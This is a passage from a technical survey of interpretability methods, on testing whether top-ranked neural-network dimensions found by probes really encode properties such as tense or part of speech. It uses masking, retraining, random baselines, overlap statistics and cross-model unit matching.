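A claim such as "these 50 dimensions encode tense" is about a set of dimensions, while a p-value covers only one at a time. Researchers usually test such a claim by giving a probe only the n top-ranked dimensions and measuring its accuracy on held-out words. They compare the result with the accuracy on all dimensions, on the n lowest-ranked ones and, ideally, on n chosen at random. If the ranking is good, the top set should come close to the full accuracy, the bottom set should do badly, and random sets should fall in between.

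*From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) applies this test to a vision-language model in which small components called routers decide which parts of the model process each token. Using only training data, the paper fits a probe on all 6,144 router outputs and ranks them by the absolute size of their standardised coefficients. It then fits new probes on the top 10, the top 50 and so on up to all 6,144, and measures the accuracy of each on held-out data.

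### Masking and retraining

A researcher can restrict a probe to n dimensions in two ways. Masking keeps the trained probe and sets all other dimensions to zero in the test data. Retraining fits a new probe on the n dimensions alone.

Dalvi and colleagues did both with the 2,000 hidden-state dimensions of a recurrent translation model. A probe using all of them labelled English parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy using only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked dimensions.

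| Share of dimensions kept | Top, masked | Bottom, masked | Top, retrained | Bottom, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

Masking gives much lower figures because the probe learned its coefficients with every dimension present. Suppose ten dimensions are exact copies, each equal to 1 for past verbs and 0 for present ones. A probe might give each copy a coefficient of 1 and use a constant of −5, so that z is 5 for past verbs and −5 for present ones. If a researcher masks seven of the copies, z falls to −2 for past verbs and stays at −5 for present ones. The probe now labels every verb as present, and with balanced labels its accuracy falls to 50%. A probe retrained on the three remaining dimensions would be 100% accurate, because each of them still separates the tenses perfectly.

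Masking measures how much one trained probe relies on the remaining dimensions. Only retraining gives evidence about whether those dimensions are sufficient, because it measures how well a new probe can predict the property from them.

Masking is also a lenient test of a ranking by coefficients. The lowest-ranked dimensions have small coefficients by definition, so a probe restricted to them has little left except its constants and gives nearly every word the same label. When Dalvi and colleagues made the penalties extremely strong, accuracy on English parts of speech settled at 14.30%, presumably the score for giving every word the same tag. When they masked all but the bottom tenth of dimensions, accuracy was barely higher, at 15.8%. Masking would produce some gap between the top and bottom sets for almost any probe with unequal coefficients, whatever the network encodes, though Dalvi and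 colleagues take the wide gap they found as evidence that the ranking is correct.

### What the lowest-ranked dimensions still contain

Retraining the probe shrinks the accuracy gap between the top and bottom tenth from 54 percentage points to 8.5. With 20% of the dimensions, the gap after retraining is 4 points. Accuracy with the bottom tenth rose from 15.8% to 80.6% without any change to the translation model, so those 200 dimensions already contained a good deal of information about parts of speech. The first probe gave them little weight because the same information was available in other dimensions.

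The 1,800 dimensions outside the top tenth also carry information about the property. A probe on only the 400 lowest-ranked dimensions is 87.2% accurate. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the network but unevenly, with more of it towards the top of the ranking. The experiment doesn't show what form this redundancy takes. The bottom dimensions could be noisy copies of the top ones, or each could carry a different small clue that is useful only in combination with many others.

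The bottom set does not always recover so well. Dalvi and colleagues also tested a language model in which the lowest-ranked tenth reached only 41.7% on German part-of-speech tagging, against 87.2% for the top tenth. Averaged over four tagging tasks, the gap between the top and bottom tenths after retraining was 12.8 points in the translation models and 25.5 points in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models distribute information more widely, but warn that the difference could come from the architecture. The translation model reads each sentence in both directions and the language model in only one, so with otherwise similar settings the language model would have half as many dimensions, and a tenth of them would be a smaller set.

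Part-of-speech accuracy also needs to be compared with a strong baseline. In the same experiment, giving each English word its most common tag, without using the network, was 91.6% accurate. None of the retrained subsets in the table reaches this figure, so both the top and bottom sets could owe much of their accuracy to recognising individual words.

### Random sets as a baseline

If the top dimensions predict a property better than the bottom ones, that is only weak evidence for the ranking, because the method ranked the bottom ones as the least informative. A random set of the same size is a better comparison, since it is what a researcher would have without any ranking.

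For large sets of units, the advantage over random selection can be tiny. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) compares the AUC of hallucination detectors for medical language models when they use selected or random units. In four comparisons, the selected units scored 0.0015 to 0.007 higher. The highest score was 0.8626 for selected units and 0.8584 for random ones. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) similarly found in *NeuroActiSep* that random sets of feedforward units were competitive at larger sizes, while selection could help when the set was very small. A probe on a few hundred selected units may therefore predict well without providing evidence for the ranking.

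Scores for single random dimensions can vary widely, so the researcher needs to draw many of them. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) tests the best single dimension inside an attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer. In four of five models, this dimension had an AUC of at least 0.969, while the averages for random dimensions were between 0.65 and 0.75. The gap was 1.3 to 2.5 standard deviations of the random scores. At 1.3 standard deviations, a fair number of random dimensions might do about as well as the chosen one.

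In the fifth model, Qwen3-8B, the chosen dimension had an AUC of 0.665, while random dimensions from the whole pool averaged 0.728. The whole head containing the chosen dimension still classified the examples perfectly. The paper attributes this to several dimensions carrying overlapping versions of the same signal. A researcher who tested only the head's accuracy would have had no reason to doubt the choice of dimension.

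### Separating the ranking from the probe

Even with a fair baseline, researchers usually compare two ranking methods by testing each ranking with the probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov call this the first pitfall of analysing individual units, because the resulting accuracy depends on both the ranking and the probe. A poor ranking can therefore score higher than a good one if its probe is stronger.

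Here are invented accuracies for two probes, A and B, each tested with its own ranking, the other's ranking and a random one.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 90% | 92% | 84% |
| Probe B | 78% | 80% | 70% |

Both probes do better with ranking B than with ranking A, but the usual comparison would conclude that A ranks dimensions better, because method A scores 90% and method B scores 80%. Method A scores higher only because its probe is stronger. Probe A is so much stronger that it does better with random dimensions than probe B does with the best ranking available.

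Antverg and Belinkov ran this kind of comparison on multilingual BERT. They combined each of two probes, the linear one of Dalvi and colleagues and the Gaussian one of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, with seven rankings: the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings, the reverse of each, and a random one. They tested all fourteen combinations on sets of up to 150 dimensions, retraining the probe for each set. Each of the 156 settings combined one of nine languages, one of thirteen grammatical attributes and one of three layers.

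The results fell into three patterns.

- In almost half of the settings, every ranking in its proper order beat the random ranking, which in turn beat every reversed one. This is what researchers would hope to find.
- In a second group, the Gaussian probe was so accurate that, beyond a certain set size, it did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own ranking.
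- In the third group, the Gaussian probe failed early, and the linear probe beat it even when the linear probe had a random or reversed ranking and the Gaussian probe had its own.

In the last two patterns, the usual comparison would mostly have measured probe quality. The rankings still contained information. Across the 156 settings as a whole, each probe was significantly more accurate with a ranking in its proper order than with the random one, and more accurate with the random one than with a reversed ranking. The settings are not independent, because the three layers of one model share the same words, so the significance tests overstate the evidence somewhat. But the pattern is consistent, and Antverg and Belinkov found very similar results in XLM-R, another multilingual model.

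Holding the probe fixed also lets us compare the rankings. With small sets of dimensions, the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than using its own. As the sets grew, its own ranking became the better of the two. The Probeless ranking gave decent results but was usually worse than the other two.

Antverg and Belinkov attribute the crossover to two weaknesses of the Gaussian method: its greedy selection is more likely to miss the best set as n grows, and it ranks informative dimensions too low if they don't follow a bell curve. When each probe used its own ranking, the Gaussian probe also beat the linear probe with 10 or 50 dimensions but lost to it with 150.

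Testing every ranking with every probe doesn't always identify a single best ranking. If two dimensions predict tense only through a curved boundary, a ranking that puts them first will do well with a Gaussian probe and poorly with a linear one. The researcher can then say which ranking is better only after specifying what kind of probe should be able to decode the property.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* proposes its optimal search as another way to avoid this problem. If the search proves that no other set of units does better, a low score cannot be due to a poor choice. However, the proof holds only for a particular strength of L2 penalty, and for larger k the search often ran out of time before completing the proof.

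### Memorised words

Part of the Gaussian probe's advantage came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov measured this with selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on the real property with its accuracy on labels assigned to words at random. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced this random-label test, called a control task, in 2019.

Suppose one probe is 95% accurate on tense and 75% accurate on the control task, while another scores 92% and 55%. The first has a selectivity of 20 points and the second 37. The second probe is slightly less accurate on tense, but its accuracy is better evidence that the dimensions encode tense.

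In every setting, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe beyond a certain set size, whichever ranking it used. One likely reason is that the linear probe has fewer parameters. With 50 dimensions and two labels, it has 51 parameters, while a Gaussian probe has 50 means and 1,275 distinct variances and covariances for each label. This gives the Gaussian probe far more capacity to fit the peculiarities of frequent words.

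Memorisation is especially helpful for parts of speech, because classes such as pronouns and determiners contain a small number of very common words. The Gaussian probe did exceptionally well in most of the part-of-speech settings. Antverg and Belinkov had dropped labels with fewer than 100 word types, which makes memorising harder, so the effect might otherwise have been larger.

Selectivity depends on both the probe and the set of dimensions. When selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the set encodes tense, though the set may still encode it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* recommends sparse probes partly because a classifier with few coefficients has little capacity to memorise.

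### Four probes on the same random sets

Stańczak and colleagues compared four probes without using rankings. For each of several set sizes, they drew 100 random sets of BERT dimensions and tested all four probes on the same sets, so any difference in the results is due to the probes. They trained each probe once for all set sizes instead of retraining it for every set. The table shows averages over 29 combinations of language and attribute. The last column gives the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that each probe removed.

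| Probe | Accuracy, 10 dims | Accuracy, 50 dims | Accuracy, 250 dims | Accuracy, all 768 | Uncertainty removed, 50 dims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable, conditional Poisson | 66% | 73% | 86% | 93% | 18% |
| Latent-variable, Poisson | 62% | 70% | 86% | 94% | 3% |
| Linear, masked | 51% | 59% | 77% | 95% | −18% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 80% | 88% | 87% | −120% |

Of the four probes, the masked linear probe is the most accurate on the full representation and the least accurate on ten dimensions. The masking experiments of Dalvi and colleagues show the same effect, so a probe's accuracy on the full representation is a poor guide to how well it works on small sets of dimensions.

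The best probe also depends on the measure. For small sets, the Gaussian probe is the best choice by accuracy, but conditional Poisson sampling is better by uncertainty. With 50 dimensions, the Gaussian probe has the highest accuracy and by far the worst uncertainty score. Its negative score means that its probabilities are less useful than quoting how common each value is. The Gaussian probe often picks the right value but makes some very confident mistakes, and accuracy doesn't take confidence into account.

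Stańczak and colleagues retrained a linear probe on every random set of dimensions. For six of the combinations, the average accuracy was 58% with 10 dimensions, 75% with 50, 89% with 250 and 94% with all 768. About a third of BERT's dimensions, chosen at random, came within five points of the full accuracy. This is direct evidence of redundancy that doesn't depend on any ranking. It also means that a top-n set with hundreds of dimensions needs high accuracy to beat a random set of the same size.

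### How accuracy changes with n

A curve of accuracy against n is more informative than a single top-n score. If the curve rises steeply and then levels off, a few dimensions hold most of what the probe can read. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues report an average of about 35 dimensions per grammatical attribute for BERT and about 10 for fastText. They read both numbers off averaged curves of this kind, without a formal cut-off.

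The figure of 35 depends on the Gaussian probe, whose estimates can get worse as dimensions are added. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore report, for each number of dimensions, the best score from any set of that size or smaller, so their curves can never fall. They also found that using the whole vector instead of 50 dimensions improved accuracy little or not at all. But in the comparison by Stańczak and colleagues, the Gaussian probe was 87% accurate on all 768 dimensions and the linear probe 95%. So a Gaussian curve may level off because the probe can't use more dimensions, even if they contain further information.

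The number of labels also affects the curve. For grammatical gender, Stańczak and colleagues found flatter curves in Russian and Polish, which have three genders, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two. They infer that gender information is more dispersed in the first pair. But telling three classes apart is harder than telling two apart, and may take more dimensions even if the information for each distinction is equally concentrated.

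*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports F1 scores for probes that use one to eight feedforward units, averaged over models and more than 100 features. The F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples it identifies.

| Selection method | 1 unit | 3 units | 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 |
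| L1 coefficients | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 |

Selection helps a lot here, most of all for a single unit. The random scores are probably too high, because the first cut by mean difference had removed the least promising units from each layer, and the paper reports the best layer. The real advantage over arbitrary units may therefore be greater than the table shows.

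Mean difference is better than L1 coefficients for one unit but worse for three or more. A likely reason is that mean difference can select several units that carry the same information. Antverg and Belinkov also found that the best ranking method for small sets is not necessarily the best for larger ones.

Sparse probes did poorly at telling false factual statements from true ones. Accuracy kept improving as units were added, up to about 1,024 units, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected the model's response to an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself. For two-word phrases such as "social security", the probe's loss fell steadily with more units and then abruptly stopped falling. The paper suggests that the point where it stopped may indicate how many units the model uses for a phrase.

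A slow rise may occur because the property is in superposition, or because it is a combination of simpler properties. The paper's example is a feature for being an athlete, which a network could represent with separate units for baseball players, footballers and so on. No single unit would then predict the feature well, although each would have a clear meaning. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by looking at when the individual units are active.

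### Why the best sets are not nested

Every ranking produces nested sets, since the top two dimensions always include the top one. The best possible sets need not be nested. Suppose s is +1 for past verbs and −1 for present ones, in equal numbers, and four dimensions contain

A = s + e
B = a near-copy of A
C = s + n
D = n

where e and n are independent bell-shaped noise with variances of 1 and 4. Alone, A and B each classify 84% of verbs correctly, C classifies 69%, and D is no better than guessing. But C − D equals s exactly, so C and D together are perfect.

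| Set size | Scoring each dimension alone | Greedy selection | Best possible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 84% | A: 84% | A: 84% |
| 2 | A, B: 84% | A, C: 87% | C, D: 100% |
| 3 | A, B, C: 87% | A, C, D: 100% | C, D and either other: 100% |

(B could replace A throughout.) The best pair doesn't contain the best single dimension, so no ranking of these four dimensions is optimal at every n. Rankings that start with A are suboptimal at n = 2, and rankings that start with C are suboptimal at n = 1.

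The example also shows that a top-n set can score badly even when every dimension in it is informative. A and B are the two best individual dimensions, but B adds almost nothing to A. On its own, C predicts much less well than B, but adding it to A helps more because its noise is independent of A's. Even a dimension that is useless on its own can belong in the best set.

### Choosing n

A ranking doesn't determine how many of its top dimensions to keep, and researchers use very different rules. Dalvi and colleagues kept a share of the weight mass or a share of all dimensions. Durrani and colleagues kept enough dimensions to come within half a point of the full probe's accuracy, while Karwa and Singh kept enough to reach 95% of the full accuracy.

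The number of dimensions that seem to encode a property can depend greatly on the accuracy threshold. For the retrained English part-of-speech probe, 95% of the full accuracy is 88.8%, and the top 200 dimensions are enough to reach it. Staying within half a point of the full accuracy requires 93.0%, which even the top 400 don't reach. At a threshold of 90% of the full accuracy, or 84.2%, the 300 lowest-ranked dimensions would pass.

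The reported n can also depend on the amount of training data. With few examples, a probe may overfit when it has many dimensions, so its accuracy levels off after fewer dimensions. More examples could let the same probe benefit from further dimensions, which would raise n even though the network is the same.

A study can avoid most of this arbitrariness by reporting the whole curve or by fixing the values of n in advance. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* fixed them in advance. If a study must use a single n, it should choose it on validation data and measure accuracy on separate test data. It can then compare the top-n set with random sets of the same size, retraining the same probe on each.

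To claim that only the top n dimensions encode a property, the researcher also has to train a probe on all the other dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* warns that sparse probes can miss important units that are redundant with the chosen ones. It suggests finding them by iterative pruning, in which the researcher selects a set, removes it, and searches again among the remaining units. In the four-dimension example, removing C and D after the first search would still leave A, which is 84% accurate alone. If accuracy is still high after several rounds, the first set was only one of many that predict the property well.

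## Agreement across methods, datasets, languages and models

A ranking is more convincing if other methods and data produce a similar one. But any two rankings of the same 768 dimensions will share some of their top dimensions, so researchers need to know how much overlap to expect by chance.

### Overlap by chance

Two random sets of 100 dimensions out of 768 share 100 × 100/768 ≈ 13 members on average, because each member of one set has a 100/768 chance of being in the other. Three random sets share 100 × (100/768)² ≈ 1.7 members on average. An overlap of 13 between two sets is a Jaccard similarity of 13/187, or about 0.07. Jaccard similarities look low compared with the percentage of members shared. For example, two lists of 100 that share half their members have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33.

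The hypergeometric test turns an overlap into a p-value. The probability that two random sets of 100 share exactly x members is

P(x) = C(100, x) × C(668, 100 − x) / C(768, 100)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The p-value is the sum of P(x) over the observed overlap and all larger ones. For 20 shared members, it is about 0.02. With tiny sets from a huge pool, a single shared unit is enough for significance: Cavus and colleagues got p = 0.0001 for two lists of hallucination units with one unit in common.

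The test assumes that every set of 100 dimensions is equally likely to rank at the top, which is not true even of meaningless rankings. Suppose 100 of the 768 dimensions have three times the standard deviation of the rest. A researcher labels words at random, ranks the raw dimensions by difference of means, then repeats this with new random labels. Chance differences are three times as large in the high-variance dimensions, so about 54 of these reach the top 100 each time. The two top-100 lists will share about 33 dimensions on average. The test gives a p-value below one in a million, although neither list reflects a property.

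Correlated dimensions make large overlaps between unrelated rankings more likely. Suppose the dimensions come in about 77 groups of ten near-copies, and each ranking puts whole groups at the top. Two unrelated rankings still share 13 dimensions on average, but because the overlap comes in steps of ten, they share 20 or more about 38% of the time, compared with 2% without the grouping.

A fairer baseline is the overlap between rankings for shuffled labels, or for unrelated properties in the same model. Antverg and Belinkov found that every pair of Probeless rankings they compared in layer 7 of XLM-R shared at least as many of its top 100 dimensions as chance predicts, and usually more, even when the rankings were for different attributes. They suggest that some dimensions encode several attributes, but a group of high-variance dimensions could produce the same pattern.

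### Six methods compared

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, ranked the layer-output dimensions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R with six methods. Five were Probeless, Linguistic Correlation Analysis, the Gaussian probe, and two logistic regressions, one with only an L1 penalty and one with only an L2 penalty. The sixth, IoU, takes the words on which a dimension exceeds a threshold and computes their Jaccard similarity with the words that have the property. Each property was a single tag, such as one part of speech, and the probes had to distinguish words with the tag from an equal number of other words.

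Nobody knows the true list of dimensions for a tag, so Fan and colleagues score each method by its agreement with the others. One score is the average Jaccard similarity between a method's top set and those of the other methods. The other, NeuronVote, gives each dimension points according to its position in every method's list, builds a combined list from the totals, and measures each method's similarity to that list. The table shows both scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over three layers and top sets of 10, 30 and 50 dimensions. The last column is the accuracy of an unpenalised linear probe on the top 30 dimensions, averaged over all layers.

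| Method | Average similarity to other methods | NeuronVote | Probe accuracy, top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 | 92% |
| Linguistic Correlation Analysis | 0.258 | 0.514 | not reported |
| L1 penalty | 0.240 | 0.473 | 93% |
| L2 penalty | 0.177 | 0.362 | 95% |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 91% |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | not reported |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 | 81% |

Probeless, which ranks dimensions by difference of means, agrees best with the other ranking methods. It also had the highest NeuronVote score in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer. In the ninth, layer 1 of BERT, Linguistic Correlation Analysis scored slightly higher.

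Only the best-matched pairs of methods share over 60% of their rankings, although the paper's abstract reports this of the methods generally. The overlap reached 66% between Probeless and Linguistic Correlation Analysis, and 64% between Linguistic Correlation Analysis and the L1 probe. It never exceeded 29% between the L2 probe and any other method, or 30% between Probeless and IoU.

### Is agreement a sign of correctness?

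Fan and colleagues hypothesise that dimensions are more informative if several methods find them. This would be reasonable if the methods' errors were independent, but some of the methods are closely related. Linguistic Correlation Analysis is the L1 probe with an L2 penalty added, and both penalties had a strength of 0.01 in this study. When Dalvi and colleagues added an L2 penalty to an L1 penalty at those same strengths, their probe's accuracy fell only from 47.73% to 46.06%. If the L2 penalty had a similarly small effect in Fan and colleagues' study, the two methods were nearly the same probe.

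Probeless and L1 probes are mathematically linked, though they look very different. A strong enough L1 penalty sets every coefficient to zero. As the penalty weakens, the first coefficient to become nonzero belongs to the dimension that reduces the probe's loss fastest. With balanced labels, this is the dimension with the largest difference of means, so a heavily penalised L1 probe starts with the same dimension as Probeless. The two lists diverge later because a second dimension that resembles the first does little to reduce the probe's loss further. The mathematical link probably explains some of the 66% overlap.

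Methods can also share a bias towards high-variance dimensions, since both Probeless and penalised probes favour these when the data are not standardised. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in a search for units that respond to particular languages, where two distance measures that depend on a unit's scale both ranked the units with the largest variance first.

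Disagreement also doesn't show that a method is wrong. The L2 probe agrees with the other methods much less than Probeless does, yet its top dimensions gave the highest accuracy at every set size from 30 to 100. Fan and colleagues object that accuracy favours rankings that come from a probe. That may be true, but the L1 ranking also comes from a probe, and its accuracy was hardly better than that of Probeless.

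Of the six methods, the Gaussian method agrees least with the others, but its ranking was the best for small sets of units in Antverg and Belinkov's tests. It selects units greedily, so it should disagree with methods that rank near-identical units together.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could act as a "lobby" and skew the vote, and they recommend looking at individual pairs as well. Their scores are useful for spotting an unusual ranking, but they don't show whether it is worse.

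Even a change in how researchers measure a unit's activity can replace most of the units selected. *Readable but Not Controllable* twice selected feedforward units for detecting hallucinations, once by their raw values and once by their share of the block's output. In four comparisons, the two top-50 lists shared one to four units, and the top-500 lists shared roughly 45 to 70.

### The same model with other data

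Some rankings are very stable. *NeST* (2026) uses logistic regression to select "safety neurons" that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Retraining the probe with different random seeds produced sets with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.77 (about 0.9 for the Llama models and 0.63 to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 and Phi). With a different set of harmful prompts, the average was 0.90. This second test was easier than it sounds because the harmless prompts, half of each comparison, stayed the same. Even so, new data surprisingly altered the lists less than a new seed did, which suggests that random variation in training the probe decides many of the borderline cases.

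Other selections are less stable. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses attribution scores and five random seeds to find the parts of two protein models that detect repeated sequences. Of the units selected at least once, 3,394 of 9,461 in one model and 3,510 of 19,233 in the other were selected in four or more of the five runs. Whole attention heads were selected much more consistently than single units.

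*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts from a unit rather than a property, and tests whether a method always assigns that unit the same concept. The researchers resample the dataset with replacement, rerun the method on each sample, and measure how often the most common concept comes up. This detects results that depend on a few examples, but not a bias that every sample shares.

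Comparing lists can also show that what was treated as one property is really several. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* selects, separately for each of several text generators, the layer-output dimensions that distinguish its output from human writing. The average Jaccard similarity between the lists was 0.073. This is about 24 times the chance level of 0.003, but two lists still typically share only about one dimension in seven. The lists for MPT and GPT-2, two models without instruction tuning, shared 12 dimensions, while the lists for an instruction-tuned model and one without instruction tuning shared almost none. BERT evidently does not have one set of dimensions for "AI-written text", because different generators leave different traces.

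Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, measure how consistently a unit contributes across a whole domain, such as mathematics or code. For each token, they take the vector that the unit adds to its block's output and calculate how far it points in the direction of the block's total output:

e = a (w · d)

Here a is the unit's value, w is the vector of weights that carries it into the output, and d is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the total. The method averages e over all tokens and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, so in principle a unit that contributes steadily ranks above one that contributes in bursts. But the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. The code data had 98,560 tokens, so a unit whose contributions have a standard deviation ten times their average would lose only about 5% of its score. With this much data, the method ranks units almost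 entirely by their average contribution.

They then compared the top 1% of units in each layer for mathematics, code and Wikipedia text. Of the feedforward units in at least one of the three lists, 8.5% were in all three. For the output channels of attention layers, the figure was 26.4%. Random lists would give about 0.003%. A unit can therefore be consistent within a domain without being specific to it. To find domain-specific units, Wang and colleagues remove those that also rank highly on Wikipedia text.

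The same paper reports Jaccard similarities of at least 0.98 between the lists when the statistical model's prior changes. This is weak evidence that the ranking is right, because with so many tokens the prior hardly affects the scores, and the lists would be stable even if they were wrong.

### One model, many languages

A multilingual model represents every language in the same dimensions, so rankings for different languages can be compared within one network. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov found that the Probeless rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 dimensions, compared with 13 expected by chance. Rankings by probe coefficient were less consistent across languages, and Gaussian rankings were hardly consistent at all.

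All three methods ranked dimensions of the same representations, so the differences are due to the methods. If two dimensions carry the same information about number, greedy selection may pick one for Spanish and the other for French, while Probeless ranks both highly in both languages. The Gaussian result is therefore compatible with a shared encoding, but it counts against the claim that only the dimensions on one of the Gaussian lists encode number.

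In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) studied 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories in the last layer of multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R. They used the latent-variable probe with Poisson sampling to select 50 dimensions for each combination of language, category and model. No dictionary form appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes could not succeed by memorising words. On average, two languages shared about 10 of their 50 dimensions for a category, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

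They tested the overlap between each pair of languages against random selection and corrected for the number of pairs. The table gives the share of pairs with significant overlap for some of the larger categories.

| Category | Pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
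| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

Over all 14 categories, about 14% of pairs had a significant overlap in multilingual BERT. The other 86% may still share dimensions, because two lists with the average overlap of 10 have a p-value of about 0.0008, which is not small enough to be significant after correction for hundreds of pairs.

The number of significant pairs is also a poor measure of how many dimensions languages share. Stańczak and colleagues conclude that XLM-R large shares fewer dimensions between languages than XLM-R base, yet the large model has more significant pairs for number and part of speech. One likely reason is that the large model has 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, so less overlap is expected by chance and a smaller overlap can be significant.

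Overlap was higher between closely related languages and strongly correlated with the amount of text a language had in the model's training data. It was generally lower for categories with many values. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that more text gives better representations, which the languages then share more. Noise in the rankings may also contribute. If two rankings from different sentences in the same language would share only 25 of 50 dimensions, then 20 shared dimensions between two languages is close to the maximum. Comparing rankings from two halves of each language's data would show this maximum.

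### Finding counterparts in another network

Dimension 12 of one network corresponds to dimension 12 of an independently trained network only by chance. Swapping units 12 and 407 of a feedforward block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. The order of the units comes from the random initialization, so two networks could have identical units in different orders. The coordinates of layer outputs can also be reordered without changing the function, provided that every layer adopts the new order.

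Unit numbers can be compared between a model and its fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning starts from the original's weights and usually changes them only a little. Cavus and colleagues make this comparison between Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model fine-tuned from it.

For independently trained networks, researchers match units by behaviour. Dalvi and colleagues split their translation data into three parts and trained a model on each, with different starting weights. They ran all three on the same text and scored dimension j of model i by its highest correlation with any dimension of another model:

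score(i, j) = max ρ(M_ij, M_i′j′), over all i′ ≠ i and all j′

M_ij lists the values that the dimension takes over the text. The method needs no labels because it assumes that dimensions which reappear in several models are important to the task. Several of the top dimensions tracked a word's position in the sentence, and the highest-ranked of these were the same ones that a probe for position had found. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 dimensions were also in the top 50 by variance or by distance from the mean, so high variance does not explain the ranking. The formula as printed uses signed correlations, so it would miss a dimension in another model that behaves identically but with the opposite sign.

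A unit can have a high correlation without being informative. Saletta and Ferretti (2021), in *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings*, applied a similar score to 30 small networks trained on Java code. Many of the units with the highest scores were almost never active. Two units that are active only on the same single program are perfectly correlated, but they carry very little information. The remaining units had maximum correlations of only 0.4 to 0.6, and Saletta and Ferretti judged the method unsuitable for their networks.

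The highest of thousands of correlations will also be fairly high by chance. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, correct for this with a random-rotation baseline, much like the one for probes. For each feedforward unit, they find its highest correlation with any unit in another model. They then apply a random, approximate rotation to the other model's layers, find the unit's highest correlation with any of the resulting coordinates, and subtract this from the original correlation.

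"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, using 100 million tokens. It called a unit universal if its correlation with its best match in each other model exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5 on average. Only 1,253 of 98,304 units in GPT-2 medium met this threshold, or about 1%. The figure was also about 1% for a small Pythia model, and 4% for GPT-2 small. The universal units were usually silent but occasionally very active, and most responded to something clear, such as medical text or a comma just before the current word. Matches should be easier to find between models with the same architecture and training data, as these had, so most lists of units from one network probably have few exact counterparts in another. The networks could still represent the same properties through different combinations of units.

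The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues admit. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training and found that 5.7% of units were universal at this threshold three quarters of the way through. The share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. Over 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next, as one would expect if training mostly refines existing units.

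Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the comparison to different model families, with up to 30 billion parameters. They counted two feedforward units as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation. The number of matches grew with the number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 50 times as many units would therefore have only 7 to 15 times as many matches, so a smaller share of its units would have a match. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. The matched units also became more selective as models grew. Dravid and colleagues explain both results by superposition. They propose that the most important features get their own units in every network, while each network mixes the rest in its own way.

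Researchers can compare networks without matching their units, by looking at how many dimensions a probe needs, how quickly accuracy rises with n, or which layers hold the top dimensions. For example, Dalvi and colleagues found a contrast between closed and open word classes that held for English, French and German tags. Such counts are comparable only if the networks have similar widths and the researchers use the same probe and cut-off.

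### Transfer without overlap

Researchers sometimes train a probe on one dataset and test it on another without retraining. If it does well, the probe transfers. A probe can transfer even if the two datasets have different top dimensions, and it can fail to transfer even if they have the same ones.

The overlap between two languages' top-ranked dimensions does not reliably show whether a probe trained on one language will work on the other. Suppose two dimensions are near-copies in both English and Spanish, and each is high for past-tense verbs. A sparse probe might pick the first for English and the second for Spanish. The two lists then don't overlap, yet each probe works almost perfectly on the other language. Now suppose one dimension is high for past-tense verbs in English and low for them in Spanish. It tops both lists, so the overlap is complete, but the English probe gets nearly every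 Spanish verb wrong. Probeless cannot detect this reversal because it ranks dimensions by absolute differences.

Cavus and colleagues report that their hallucination probes transferred between every pair of question sets, although the lists of selected units overlapped only partly or not at all. They take this as evidence that each list captures a more general signal. If so, the signal is not confined to the units on any one list.

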